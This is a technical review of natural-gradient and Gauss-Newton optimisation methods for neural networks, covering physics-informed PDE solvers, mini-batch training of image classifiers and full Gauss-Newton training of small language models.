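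G w = −∇L, with G_ij = ⟨∂_i u_θ, ∂_j u_θ⟩

The chosen inner product determines the Gram matrix G, and w = −G†∇L solves the system even when some derivatives are linearly dependent. The network moves along the orthogonal projection of d, as in models with fewer weights than data points. Müller and Zeinhofer prove that the remaining error shrinks with the square of the step size.

A model with two weights shows how much the choice matters. Let u = θ₁ sin(πx) + θ₂ sin(10πx), which satisfies the boundary conditions for any weights, and let the loss be ½∫(u″ + g)² dx. Assume the solution is a sum of the same two waves. The table gives the rate at which the error in each wave decays.

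| Flow | Entries of G | Rate for sin(πx) | Rate for sin(10πx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient flow | identity matrix | 48.7 | 487,000 |
| Distance between values | ∫ ∂_i u ∂_j u dx | 97.4 | 974,000 |
| Distance between slopes | ∫ ∂_i u′ ∂_j u′ dx | 9.87 | 987 |
| Distance between second derivatives | ∫ ∂_i u″ ∂_j u″ dx | 1 | 1 |

The natural gradient based on values is no better than ordinary gradient flow, because the two rates still differ by a factor of 10,000. Only the last metric makes the two rates equal.

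The right metric depends on the loss. The deep Ritz method minimises ½∫(u′)² dx − ∫gu dx, whose minimum is at the same solution. The second derivative of this loss in function space is ∫v′w′ dx, so the metric based on slopes gives both waves a rate of 1.

### Energy natural gradient

Müller and Zeinhofer's 2023 method, energy natural gradient descent, uses the second derivative of the loss in function space as the metric. For a linear equation, the loss is ½a(u − u*, u − u*), where u* is the solution and a is this metric. Newton's method in function space would therefore subtract the whole error u − u* in one step. The network takes the projection of this step:

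change in u_θ = −η × projection of (u_θ − u*)

The method can move u_θ toward u* even though u* is unknown, because the right side of the linear system requires only a(∂_i u_θ, u_θ − u*), which equals the derivative of the loss with respect to weight i.

Newton's method applied directly to the weights behaves differently from the energy natural gradient because its Hessian also includes the curvature of the network. In Müller and Zeinhofer's comparison on a Poisson equation (−Δu = f, the multidimensional version of −u″ = g), it beat first-order optimisers, but its final error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of the energy natural gradient.

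In their 2023 experiments, they compared the method with gradient descent, Adam and BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the inverse Hessian from successive gradients. They also tried a natural gradient with a Sobolev metric, which sums the squared differences in values and in derivatives. The table shows the median relative error over ten random starts.

| Method | Poisson equation in two dimensions | Heat equation | Nonlinear equation, deep Ritz loss |
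|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Adam | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BFGS | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sobolev metric | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Energy metric | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the Poisson equation, a network with 257 weights was trained on 1,020 sample points. Energy natural gradient descent took 500 steps and 43 seconds, while Adam took 200,000 steps and about two hours.

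The Sobolev metric worked only for the nonlinear equation, where it is almost the same as the energy metric. It probably failed on the Poisson equation because of errors whose Laplacian Δu is zero. These errors change the loss only through their boundary values, but those that oscillate quickly have large second derivatives and so a very large Sobolev norm, which makes them decay slowly. An error that completes five cycles along one side of the square decays at a rate about 60,000 times lower than under the energy metric.

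On the Poisson equation, the relative error fell from near 1 to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in 500 steps. The result is accurate, but the error fell by an average of only about 3% per step, far from the ideal of removing all of it in one full step. Müller and Zeinhofer chose each step size by a line search, which tries several values between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Runs occasionally failed. The worst of the ten on the heat equation ended with a relative error of 0.56, though a short period of ordinary training beforehand usually prevented such failures.

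For nonlinear equations, the second derivative of the squared violation can have negative eigenvalues, in which case it no longer defines a distance. Gauss-Newton avoids this by linearising the equation at the current u_θ. In *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning*, King, Berzins and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to networks that represent surfaces, where the constraints concern slopes and curvatures. They report faster convergence and higher accuracy than with Adam or L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that uses less memory.

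### Cut-offs and sudden drops in the loss

Schwencke and Furtlehner's method, ANaGRAM, computes the singular value decomposition of J and ignores singular values below a fixed cut-off. For linear equations, its updates match the energy natural gradient. On a Laplace equation in five dimensions, with 449 weights and 4,500 sample points, an ANaGRAM run took 488 seconds, compared with 4,960 for energy natural gradient descent and 1,290 for Adam. Schwencke and Furtlehner report that Adam and gradient descent got stuck at high errors in all four of their tests.

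The ANaGRAM update is also related to Green's functions. The Green's function of a linear equation gives the response to a load concentrated at a single point, so integrating it against g yields the solution. An ANaGRAM step applies the Green's function of the equation restricted to the changes the network can make. A step with η = 1 solves the equation to first order. Early in training, the available changes may fit the solution poorly, so small steps are safer, and full steps make sense only near the end.

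In *AMSTRAMGRAM*, Schwencke, Shilova and colleagues (2025) observed that the training loss typically falls slowly at first and then drops suddenly, instead of following the exponential law. To find out why, they split the violation into components along the singular directions of J and measured how much remained after removing the first N components. Late in training, the components with the smallest retained singular values had already vanished. The components with the largest singular values remained and accounted for most of the loss, which dropped when they disappeared. Under the ideal flow with a cut-off, all retained components would shrink at the same rate.

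When a run never reached the drop, Schwencke and colleagues raised the cut-off to keep only the directions that still contained a sizeable violation. A single step could then remove most of the loss, and the line search chose a step size close to 1. The researchers suggest that the network was in the lazy regime by then. It is also likely that the small singular values kept by the lower cut-off had required large weight changes, so the line search had to shorten the whole step, including the part that would have removed the large components.

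The AMStraMGRAM algorithm adjusts the singular-value cut-off during training. At first, it keeps directions until the singular value falls below the part of the violation that the kept directions leave uncorrected. Once this remainder is below a target precision, the algorithm keeps only as many directions as it needs to bring the whole violation down to the target. The full version takes two steps per iteration with different cut-offs, because a single step sometimes stalled.

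The table compares its errors with those of ANaGRAM and SSBroyden, a recent quasi-Newton method. The entries are averages over several runs, and dashes mark combinations that Schwencke and colleagues did not report.

| Equation | ANaGRAM | AMStraMGRAM | SSBroyden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – |
| Laplace, two dimensions | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – |
| Laplace, five dimensions | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
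| Allen–Cahn | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nonlinear Poisson | – | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Burgers | – | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the first two equations, the errors are close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. SSBroyden was more accurate than AMStraMGRAM on two of the three equations on which both were tested, although it uses no metric on functions. Choosing new sample points adaptively and building the boundary conditions into the network helped SSBroyden's accuracy.

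A low loss also doesn't guarantee a small error. On the nonlinear Poisson equation, AMStraMGRAM's mean squared violation was 8.5 × 10⁻²⁴, compared with 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for SSBroyden, but its average error was 73 times as large. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution has steep transitions, Schwencke and colleagues found that their network fitted the sample points but oscillated between them, along the sampling grid's lines.

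### Solving the system for larger networks

A network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units has 8,641 weights, so its Gram matrix has 75 million entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing this matrix, but the number of iterations it needs grows with the matrix's condition number, which is very large here.

Bioli, Marcati and Sangalli (2025), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient Descent for PINNs with Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, set the damping μ to ten times the machine precision times the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of G, so λ₁/μ is about 5 × 10¹⁴ in double precision. However, the eigenvalues fall off quickly, so a few directions account for most of the matrix. Bioli and colleagues approximate these directions by multiplying G by a small set of random vectors, then solve a rescaled system in which the directions no longer cause ill-conditioning. If the approximation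 is accurate and covers all eigenvalues above 10μ, the rescaled system has a condition number of at most about 11.

If the eigenvalues were 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, about 15 of them would exceed μ, however many weights the network had. In practice the eigenvalues fall more slowly, so Bioli and colleagues adjust the number of random vectors during training. If the solver runs to convergence, the rescaling changes how long it takes but not the step it finds. K-FAC replaces G with an approximation, so it takes a different step. Bioli and colleagues report large speed-ups over earlier natural gradient methods and results competitive with other leading optimisers.

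These savings suit problems with more sample points than weights. For small batches, the data-space form takes less computation. *Improving Energy Natural Gradient Descent through Woodbury, Momentum, and Randomization* (Guzmán-Cordero, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Woodbury formula to work in this form and adapts a momentum method from quantum chemistry.

### Momentum

Under ideal conditions, momentum helps little because every error component already shrinks at the same rate, but it can help when the model's curvature slows training. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* develops versions of the heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum methods by discretising a flow in function space. Exact momentum on a curved surface would require following its geodesics, which often takes too much computation. The paper argues that following them exactly is unnecessary, since later steps correct the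 small deviations.

For the model that moves on a circle, f = (cos θ, sin θ), momentum speeds up natural gradient descent far from the best fit but slows it nearby. Let the target be (1, 0), which the model fits perfectly at θ = 0, and start 0.01 away from the worst fit at θ = π. With η = 0.1, natural gradient descent takes 56 steps to get halfway to the best fit. Adding 0.9 times the previous step each time reduces this to 21. Near the best fit, however, momentum makes the model oscillate, and the error shrinks by about 5% per step on average, compared with 10% without momentum.

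### Equations that evolve in time

Müller and Zeinhofer solve the heat equation by treating time as an extra input to the network. Another approach advances the solution one time step after another. Many evolution equations have the form ∂u/∂t = −∇F(u), where F is an energy that decreases over time. Given the current solution u_n, the next one minimises

‖u − u_n‖²/(2τ) + F(u)

where τ is the length of the time step. These are the smaller problems to which Zheng and colleagues apply their Gauss-Newton flow, and under the conditions of their theorem the excess loss of each one decays exponentially. Stopping the flow after a finite time leaves a small error, and they prove that these errors don't build up without limit over the time steps.

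The total error stays bounded because each exact step brings solutions closer together. If F curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction, one step of length τ divides the distance between two solutions by at least 1 + τm. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the total error stays below ε(1 + τm)/(τm). For m = 1, this is 11ε with τ = 0.1 and 101ε with τ = 0.01. Shorter time steps make each problem easier for the network but require a more accurate solution to each one.

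The theorem assumes that F is differentiable on the whole function space, which excludes the heat equation in its usual form. There, F is the energy ½∫(u′)² dx, and the distance between two functions depends on their values. Some functions with finite values have infinite energy, so F is not differentiable everywhere.

### Is any metric the natural one?

Ordinary gradient descent is also natural gradient descent under a suitable metric. *Generalized Tangent Kernel* (Bai, Rosenberg and Xu, 2025) proves this for function spaces, using a generalised neural tangent kernel.

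In the two-point regression, K = [[1.01, 0.99], [0.99, 1.01]]. Let the squared length of a change v in the predictions be vᵀK⁻¹v. Then (1, 1) has length 1 and (1, −1) has length 10. These are also the lengths of the shortest weight changes that produce them, which shift the line by 1 and raise its slope by 10, respectively. Steepest descent in this metric moves the predictions along −K e, as gradient flow does. Bai and colleagues construct a metric of this kind on the entire function space, including changes the network cannot make.

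Gradient descent and the natural gradient are therefore both steepest descent in some metric. But the metric behind gradient descent depends on the weights, so measuring the slope in different units changes K and, with it, the distance between the same two functions. The energy metric depends only on the equation and the loss. Bioli and colleagues suggest choosing the metric in which the second derivative of the loss has the smallest condition number. For the two waves, the condition number is 10,000 when the metric compares values and 1 when it compares second derivatives.

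The infinite-dimensional setting also rules out some combinations of metric and loss. *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient* (Bai, Rosenberg and Xu, 2022) shows that a loss evaluated at finitely many points has no gradient under the distance between values. A narrow spike at one sample point can change the loss while having almost no length, so the gradient would have to be a sum of infinitely thin spikes. Metrics that include enough derivatives avoid this, because a narrow spike has a large slope. The formal calculation still gives the right answer after projection onto the changes the network can make to its function, which is why practitioners rarely notice the problem.

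Amari's argument for a unique metric applies to probability distributions, and the solution of −u″ = g isn't one. Adding normal noise to the model's output gives a distribution, but we have to choose whether to treat u or −u″ as the output. If we choose u, the Fisher matrix measures changes in the values of u, and the rates for the two waves differ by a factor of 10,000. If we choose −u″, the Fisher matrix is the energy Gram matrix, and the two rates are equal.

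## Image classifiers trained with exact Gauss-Newton on mini-batches

Image datasets are usually too large for an exact natural gradient step on all the data, so each step has to use a mini-batch. The law df/dt = −e then no longer holds, because a step that corrects the predictions inside the batch also changes those outside it.

### What a step does to the rest of the data

Divide the training examples into a batch B and the rest R, and let J_B and J_R be the corresponding rows of J. A full step (η = 1) changes the weights by −J_B†e_B. If J_B has full row rank, the step changes the batch predictions by −e_B, apart from the error of the linear approximation, so it fits the batch exactly. The other predictions change by

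−J_R J_B†e_B = −K_RB K_BB⁻¹e_B

where K_BB holds the entries of K for pairs of examples in the batch, and K_RB holds those that pair an example outside the batch with one inside. If the batch is a single example j, prediction i moves K_ij/K_jj times as far as prediction j.

The residuals e_R do not appear in this formula, so the step can push predictions for examples outside the batch away from their targets. Kernel regression uses the same formula to predict values at new inputs from their similarity to known ones. Each step therefore changes predictions on training examples outside the batch the same way it changes predictions on test data.

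With mini-batches, the choice of right inverse matters even for the training loss, because right inverses of J_B all change the batch's predictions in the same way but can change the other training predictions differently. When every step uses all the data, any right inverse changes all the training predictions in the same way. The table shows three ways to lower the first prediction of the two-point regression by 1.

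| Weight change | Change at x = 0.1 | Change at x = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −(0.990, 0.099, 0), the pseudo-inverse | −1 | −0.98 |
| −(0.5, 5, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| −(1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The second choice has no side effect, but finding it requires the second point's row of J.

### One data point per step

When each step uses the pseudo-inverse and is a full step on one point, taking the points in turn, the residual of the regression goes from (1, 0) to (0, −0.980), then to (0.961, 0) and (0, −0.942). Each step reduces the loss on the point it uses to zero but reduces the total loss by only 4%. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 231 steps.

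Gradient descent with its best constant step size also needs 231 steps. The counts are the same because K has the form [[a, b], [b, a]], with eigenvalues a + b and a − b, so each step of either method leaves a fraction b/a of the error. If we pick the point at random instead of alternating, half the steps reuse the point that the previous step fitted and change nothing, so training takes about twice as long.

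Smaller steps do not help. With η = 0.1, the hundredfold reduction takes about 4,100 steps. When η is small, taking one step on each of the two points changes the predictions by approximately −η[[1, 0.98], [0.98, 1]]e. The eigenvalues of this matrix, 1.98 and 0.0198, have the same ratio of 100 as those of K.

*A Sketch-and-Project Analysis of Subsampled Natural Gradient Algorithms* (2025) treats the general linear case as a randomised block Kaczmarz method, which solves a linear system by repeatedly moving to the nearest point that satisfies a few randomly chosen equations. Each batch defines a projection onto the space spanned by its rows of J, and the smallest eigenvalue of the average projection sets the convergence rate. In the regression (leaving out θ₃, which affects neither prediction), this eigenvalue is 1 if every batch contains both points and 0.02/2.02 = 0.0099 if each contains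 one. With batches of k examples, the rate can be insensitive to the k largest singular values of J, so larger batches can help when a few large eigenvalues dominate K, though a batch of one is too small to help in the regression.

### Networks with a cheap exact inverse

Practical versions of Gauss-Newton approximate the matrix or damp it heavily, so when they generalise badly, it is hard to tell whether the method or the approximation is at fault. Buffelli and colleagues avoided this problem by using reversible networks, whose inputs can be computed back from their outputs. Each block splits its input into two halves, X₁ and X₂, and updates them in turn:

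X₁ ← X₁ + W₁σ(V₂X₂)

X₂ ← X₂ + W₂σ(V₁X₁)

Training changes only the W matrices. The fixed, random V matrices expand each half to 8,000 features. Subtracting the added terms in reverse order recovers the input.

This structure gives a right inverse of J in three steps. The first maps the desired change in the outputs back to each layer through the inverse of the layers above, which takes one differentiation pass through the inverse network. The second finds the change in W that produces the desired change at that layer. Because a layer is linear in W, this requires only the pseudo-inverse of the batch's feature matrix. The third divides each layer's update by the number of layers, so that the updates together make the full correction, as in the deep linear networks of Bernacchia and colleagues.

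The MNIST network had two blocks and 12 million weights, and the CIFAR-10 network had six blocks and 147 million. With ten outputs per image, J for the larger network and a batch of 1,024 images would have 1.5 trillion entries. The layer-wise method never forms J, and its memory use grows at the same rate as gradient descent's. For numerical stability, Buffelli and colleagues dropped singular values of the feature matrices below 1% of the largest, so the inverse was exact only for the singular values they kept.

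### The same batch size, with and without new images

The first experiment trained on a fixed random sample of 1,024 images and used all of them at every step. Each optimiser had the largest learning rate at which the loss did not diverge. Gauss-Newton trained much faster than Adam and SGD on both datasets, with little variation between random seeds. Buffelli and colleagues derived the update for squared loss but trained the classifiers with cross-entropy, so the experiment tests the method's speed and not the formula exp(−2t).

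The second experiment used the full datasets in batches of 1,024 images. Gauss-Newton again improved quickly at first, but then its training and test losses stopped falling, while Adam continued to improve. The plateau was clearest on CIFAR-10, where even SGD eventually overtook Gauss-Newton. In a run of 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), Gauss-Newton did not improve on the training set after epoch 50, and its training loss tended to rise after epoch 150. Buffelli and colleagues write in their conference slides that "the method breaks down" with mini-batches.

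To find out why, they measured the loss on each batch immediately before and after the step that used it. Gauss-Newton reduced this loss far more than Adam or SGD, especially early in training. The difference lasted for 80 epochs, long after the overall losses had levelled off. The same thing happens in the regression with one point per step, where each step fits its own point exactly but the total loss hardly changes.

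### What changed inside the networks

Buffelli and colleagues also tracked the tangent kernel K during the CIFAR-10 runs. K changed very little under Gauss-Newton and SGD, which indicates the lazy regime, but changed a great deal under Adam.

They then compared each block's activations with those at the start of training, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high when both sets of activations make the same pairs of images look alike, even if individual units have changed. The activations stayed close to their initial state under Gauss-Newton and SGD but changed under Adam, starting with the later blocks. Small weight changes do not explain the Gauss-Newton result, because Gauss-Newton moved the weights about as far as Adam did. SGD moved them much less.

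### Remedies that failed

The table lists the changes that Buffelli and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. Gauss-Newton did worse than Adam in every case.

| Change | Result with mini-batches |
|---|---|
| Smaller learning rates | The plateau remained |
| Weight decay, tuned on validation data | Almost no effect |
| Damping instead of a cut-off in the feature matrices | Slightly better |
| Random noise added to the feature matrices | Less effective than damping or a cut-off |
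| Different sizes of initial weights | Larger weights worked better, but the plateau remained |
| Starting from a network trained with Adam for 50 epochs | The loss levelled off slightly below that of Gauss-Newton alone |
| No expansion to 8,000 features | The same early plateau |

Adam, by contrast, reached a lower loss than Gauss-Newton's plateau when it continued training a network that Gauss-Newton had trained for 50 epochs. Gauss-Newton had therefore not led the network into a minimum that is hard to leave. The pattern also appeared on two small regression datasets, about wine and superconductors.

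### Why did training stall?

Buffelli and colleagues suggest that Gauss-Newton overfits each batch and that the lazy regime explains the poor generalisation. The measurements support the first claim, but overfitting batches does not by itself produce a plateau. In a linear model with squared loss, a full pseudo-inverse step moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the batch, which can't increase their distance to weights that fit all the data. Training may be slow, as in the regression, but it doesn't get stuck if a perfect fit exists.

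Other right inverses don't have this guarantee. If we correct each point of the regression by changing only θ₁, as in the last row of the first table, full steps move the residual back and forth between (1, 0) and (0, −1) forever. With very small steps, the residual ends up near (0.5, −0.5), where each step undoes the previous one. The loss stalls at 0.25, although the model is linear and a perfect fit exists. Any right inverse applied to both points at once would fit the data in one full step.

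The layer-wise inverse used by Buffelli and colleagues is less extreme, but it also differs from the pseudo-inverse of the whole Jacobian. This difference may cause part of the plateau, which would be consistent with the failure of smaller learning rates. The Jacobian of their networks is too large to test this directly, but it could be tested on a small reversible network.

Conflicting batches are another possible cause. If two examples in different batches have the same input but the targets 0 and 2, full steps move the prediction back and forth between 0 and 2. With η = 0.1, it ends up alternating between about 0.95 and 1.05. Random cropping and resizing of the CIFAR-10 images could create similar conflicts, because the network rarely sees the same image twice. But smaller steps should then have helped, and the plateau also appeared on datasets without such changes to the inputs.

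The lazy regime cannot fully explain Gauss-Newton's training loss, because SGD was equally lazy and still reached a lower loss. It better explains the gap between both methods and Adam.

The lack of damping is a more serious objection. Buffelli and colleagues note that earlier applications of approximate Gauss-Newton needed damping or a cut-off, both to train successfully and to generalise. They tried damping only the feature matrices, not the other half of the inverse, which sends errors back through the upper layers. Reversible layers of this type preserve volume, so if they shrink some directions, they must stretch others. The inverse greatly magnifies errors along the shrunken directions, and ordinary damping would limit these corrections. Buffelli and colleagues suggest that a modified architecture might allow damping.

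When batches are larger, each step can disturb the model's predictions on fewer examples outside the batch, which is one reason to use larger batches when training language models with the full Gauss-Newton matrix.

### The training loss says nothing about unseen inputs

Even when every step uses all the data, the exponential law describes only the predictions on the training set. Yu, Lu and Chen (2023), in *Modify Training Directions in Function Space to Reduce Generalization Error*, give the prediction at any other input x for an infinitely wide network under natural gradient flow. In the notation used here, it is

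f(x, t) = f(x, 0) − (1 − exp(−t)) k(x)ᵀK⁻¹e(0)

where k(x) lists the tangent kernel between x and each training input. Every prediction approaches its final value at the same rate, but that value depends on the kernel. Two networks can therefore have identical training curves and make very different predictions on new data.

Yu and colleagues also split the error on new data into a part from the training set and a part from the mismatch between the training set and the true distribution. Their modified method leaves out some eigenvectors of K, which increases the first part but can reduce the second by more.

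### Does natural gradient descent generalise worse?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster training need not make generalisation worse. For very wide two-layer ReLU networks and any loss that changes no faster than the prediction does, they prove that the expected loss on new data is at most

√(2yᵀK∞⁻¹y/n) + 3√(log(6/δ)/(2n)) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here K∞ is the limiting Gram matrix for infinite width, and ε is a target error that can be made small with enough width and training steps. Gradient descent has the same bound. The proof depends on how far the weights move from their starting point, and in the lazy regime both methods can fit the data with a small movement. For a linear model that starts at zero, yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the targets. In the two-point regression it is 25.25 for the targets (−1, 0), but it would be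 1 if both targets were −1.

Equal upper bounds do not imply equal errors, and the theorem does not cover mini-batches or deep networks. Cayci adds that such bounds depend on the class of functions a network can represent, not on the training algorithm, so they are poorly suited to comparing algorithms.

Amari and colleagues calculate the error of gradient descent and natural gradient descent for linear regression with more features than examples. When natural gradient descent uses the Fisher matrix of the training inputs alone, it reaches the same solution as gradient descent, which is the fit with the smallest weights. With the Fisher matrix of the whole input distribution, which can be estimated from extra unlabelled data, it instead finds the fit with the smallest average squared output.

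Suppose there is one training example, with features 1 and 10 and target 1, and the features are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 100. Gradient descent starting from zero attributes 99% of the target to the second feature, while natural gradient descent with the full distribution's Fisher matrix attributes half to each. Gradient descent is closer to the truth if only the second feature matters, and natural gradient descent is closer if only the first does.

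Amari and colleagues prove that this version of natural gradient descent is the best of a broad class of methods at limiting the error from noisy labels. It also tends to do better than gradient descent when the model cannot represent the true function, because the part the model cannot represent acts like noise, or when the target depends mainly on low-variance features. Gradient descent does better when the labels are clean and the target is spread evenly over the features or depends on high-variance ones. Their neural network experiments showed the same trends. Buffelli and colleagues' method, which uses only the images in the current batch, does not share these advantages.

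Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) make a more pessimistic argument in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They consider networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. When such a network is trained with gradient descent or SGD, its predictions depend on the inputs only through inner products between examples. Whitening, which removes correlations between features and gives them equal variance, discards some of this information. If there are at least as many features as examples, and the whitening also uses the test inputs, all examples become perpendicular to one another. No test image then resembles any training image, so the network can do no better than chance.

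For linear models, undamped Newton steps make the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data, and very wide networks behave like linear models. Wadia and colleagues conclude that undamped second-order methods should generalise worse. In one of their experiments, a small convolutional network reached its best validation loss about a hundred times faster with undamped Gauss-Newton than with gradient descent, but its test loss was higher. These runs used the full training set in every step, so mini-batches did not cause the higher test loss.

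This is consistent with Amari and colleagues' finding that both methods can reach the same solution, because they take different paths to it, and natural gradient descent loses the benefit of stopping early.

Damping restores some of the difference between directions. Wadia and colleagues trained on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, mixing the Gauss-Newton matrix with the identity in varying proportions. Every mixture reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than gradient descent, and some, including one with about equal parts of each, also had a lower test loss. This supports the objection that Buffelli and colleagues' method lacked adequate damping, although the networks and training setups differ.

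Arbel and colleagues found that step size also affects the hidden features a network learns. They trained networks with 5,000 hidden units on 500 examples labelled by a network with five hidden units, using all the data in every step. They judged the features by fitting a new output layer to them. Larger steps improved the features learned by gradient descent but worsened those learned by Gauss-Newton. The best Gauss-Newton run used a step size of 0.01, and the best gradient descent run used 100.

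Buffelli and colleagues tried small steps and small initial weights, but neither gave their deeper networks this benefit. The comparison is indirect because they used mini-batches and reported the losses of the networks as trained, without a new output layer.

### Keeping the curvature of earlier batches

Buffelli and colleagues computed a new inverse for each batch and discarded it afterwards. Cayci's 2025 analysis of stochastic Gauss-Newton covers a method that accumulates the matrices of all batches so far:

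H_k = λI + α(J₀ᵀJ₀ + … + J_kᵀJ_k)

J_t contains the rows of J for batch t, λ is the damping and α is a constant. Each step adds −ηH_k⁻¹ times the batch gradient to the weights, then moves them back into a fixed region around their initial values if they have left it.

In the two-point regression, once both points have contributed equally often to the accumulated matrix H_k and the damping is negligible, H_k is a multiple of JᵀJ, so a step on one point leaves the other prediction unchanged. But H_k keeps growing, so the steps shrink as 1/k and the error falls as a power of k instead of exponentially.

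The general bound shows the same slowdown. After k steps, the training error of the averaged weights exceeds the best value in the region by at most the order of

(r log k + λ + 1/λ)/k + 1/√m

where m is the width and r is the rank of the average Gauss-Newton matrix along the path. K does not need to be invertible. However, r can be as large as the number of weights, so for a large network the bound may say little until training has run for very many steps.

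Cayci also bounds the gap between training and test error by bounding how much the trained network could change if one training example were different. This part does require K to stay invertible. With constant damping, one term of the bound is proportional to the number of passes through the data divided by λ, so more damping tightens the bound. But damping also adds a training error proportional to λ that doesn't vanish with more steps. Wider networks improve both bounds. Since the theory keeps the weights near their starting values, it can't show whether accumulating curvature would help a network learn new features.

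## Language models trained with the full Gauss-Newton matrix

Developers also train language models on mini-batches, but a single batch can contain millions of tokens (words and word fragments). AdamW is the usual optimiser. Newer ones, such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, also use a rough approximation of the curvature. To find out how much performance these approximations lose, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, 2025) trained small language models with the full Gauss-Newton matrix and counted the training steps.

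A language model is a classifier that outputs one logit per vocabulary entry at each position in a text, and its loss is the cross-entropy of the next token. Its Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore JᵀHJ, as for other classifiers. H has one block per token, computed from the predicted probabilities p.

### A Gauss-Newton step without the matrix

For a model with 150 million weights, JᵀHJ has 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 90 petabytes. Abreu and colleagues avoid forming it by turning the linear system into a minimisation problem. They replace the network's logits with their linear approximation z + J d, where d is the weight change, then replace the cross-entropy with its second-order approximation around the current logits. This gives a quadratic function of d:

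Q(d) = L + (p − y)ᵀJ d + ½dᵀJᵀHJ d

Setting the gradient of Q to zero gives the Gauss-Newton system JᵀHJ d = −Jᵀ(p − y), so minimising Q gives the Gauss-Newton step.

The gradient can be written as Jᵀ(p − y + H J d) and evaluated from right to left. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows a small weight change through the network, gives J d. Multiplying by H takes little compute, because entry k of the result is p_k times the difference between v_k and the average of v under p, where v is the change in one token's logits. Ordinary backpropagation then multiplies by Jᵀ. This takes one more forward pass than a standard gradient.

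Muon minimises Q in small inner steps. For the 150-million-weight model, each inner step uses 128 new sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 240 million tokens allows about 1,800 inner steps, all on the same linearised network. A line search then tries the full weight change and four shorter ones, down to a quarter of its length, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the real network.

Abreu and colleagues also ran Muon on the real network with the same small batches. They treat its result as an upper limit on how well their method can do, because their method uses the same optimiser on an approximate version of the same problem. A better optimiser could raise that limit.

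### Critical batch size

Doubling the batch size ideally halves the number of steps, so training uses the same amount of data. This works while noise in the gradient limits progress. Beyond some size, called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough that enlarging the batch further saves few steps.

The uneven curvature then limits progress, just as it slowed gradient descent on the two-point regression even with exact gradients. A better preconditioner (the matrix that multiplies the gradient) should therefore raise the critical batch size.

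Abreu and colleagues trained LLaMA-type models with 45 million and 150 million weights on C4, a collection of web text. They measured how many steps each optimizer needed to bring the larger model to a loss of 3.4. With AdamW, increasing the batch size stopped reducing the number of steps at about 4 million tokens. With SOAP and Muon, the number kept falling up to about 12 million tokens, then fell little more by 40 million. With Gauss-Newton, it was still falling at 40 million.

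The next experiment measured how many steps each method needed to reach a loss of 3.25 with a batch size above its own critical batch size. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1 in 26.

| Method | Batch size in tokens | Steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Gauss-Newton, layer by layer | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
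| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

The layer-by-layer version solves a separate problem for each layer and ignores the curvature between layers. It needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, even with batches half as large. This agrees with the theory for deep linear and very wide networks, where dropping the off-diagonal blocks changes only the length of the step. The layer-by-layer version needed shorter steps to stay stable, and its line search reduced them to as little as about 0.04 of the full length.

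Minimising the exact cross-entropy of the linearised network, instead of its quadratic approximation, hardly changed the results but made the line search unnecessary. This is perhaps because the quadratic approximation overshoots when the correct token has a very low probability.

### No advantage at small batch sizes

When the 150-million-weight model trained on a fixed 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed similarly up to a batch size of about 4 million tokens, but their results differed at larger sizes. With batches of 120 million tokens, which left 20 steps, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW ended above 4.4. AdamW reached 3.4 on the same data only with batches a hundred times smaller.

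The advantage depends on batch size because of gradient noise. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, analyse a quadratic loss with noisy gradients. In a direction with curvature 0.01, Newton's method takes steps a hundred times as long as SGD's at the same learning rate. This removes the error much faster but also makes the noise a hundred times larger. Noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so offsetting the increase takes a batch 10,000 times as large. They prove that on some problems SGD does better with a batch of one example and Newton's method does better with all the data in one batch, even when each uses its best learning rate.

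The same trade-off may be part of why exact Gauss-Newton plateaued on image mini-batches. The language-model batches also differ in that they contain far more outputs than the network can fit exactly.

### Training time

The drop from 292 steps to 54 does not mean that training was faster, because each Gauss-Newton step contains about 1,800 Muon steps that must run one after another, or about 99,000 in total. SOAP, by contrast, can compute the gradient for an entire batch in parallel.

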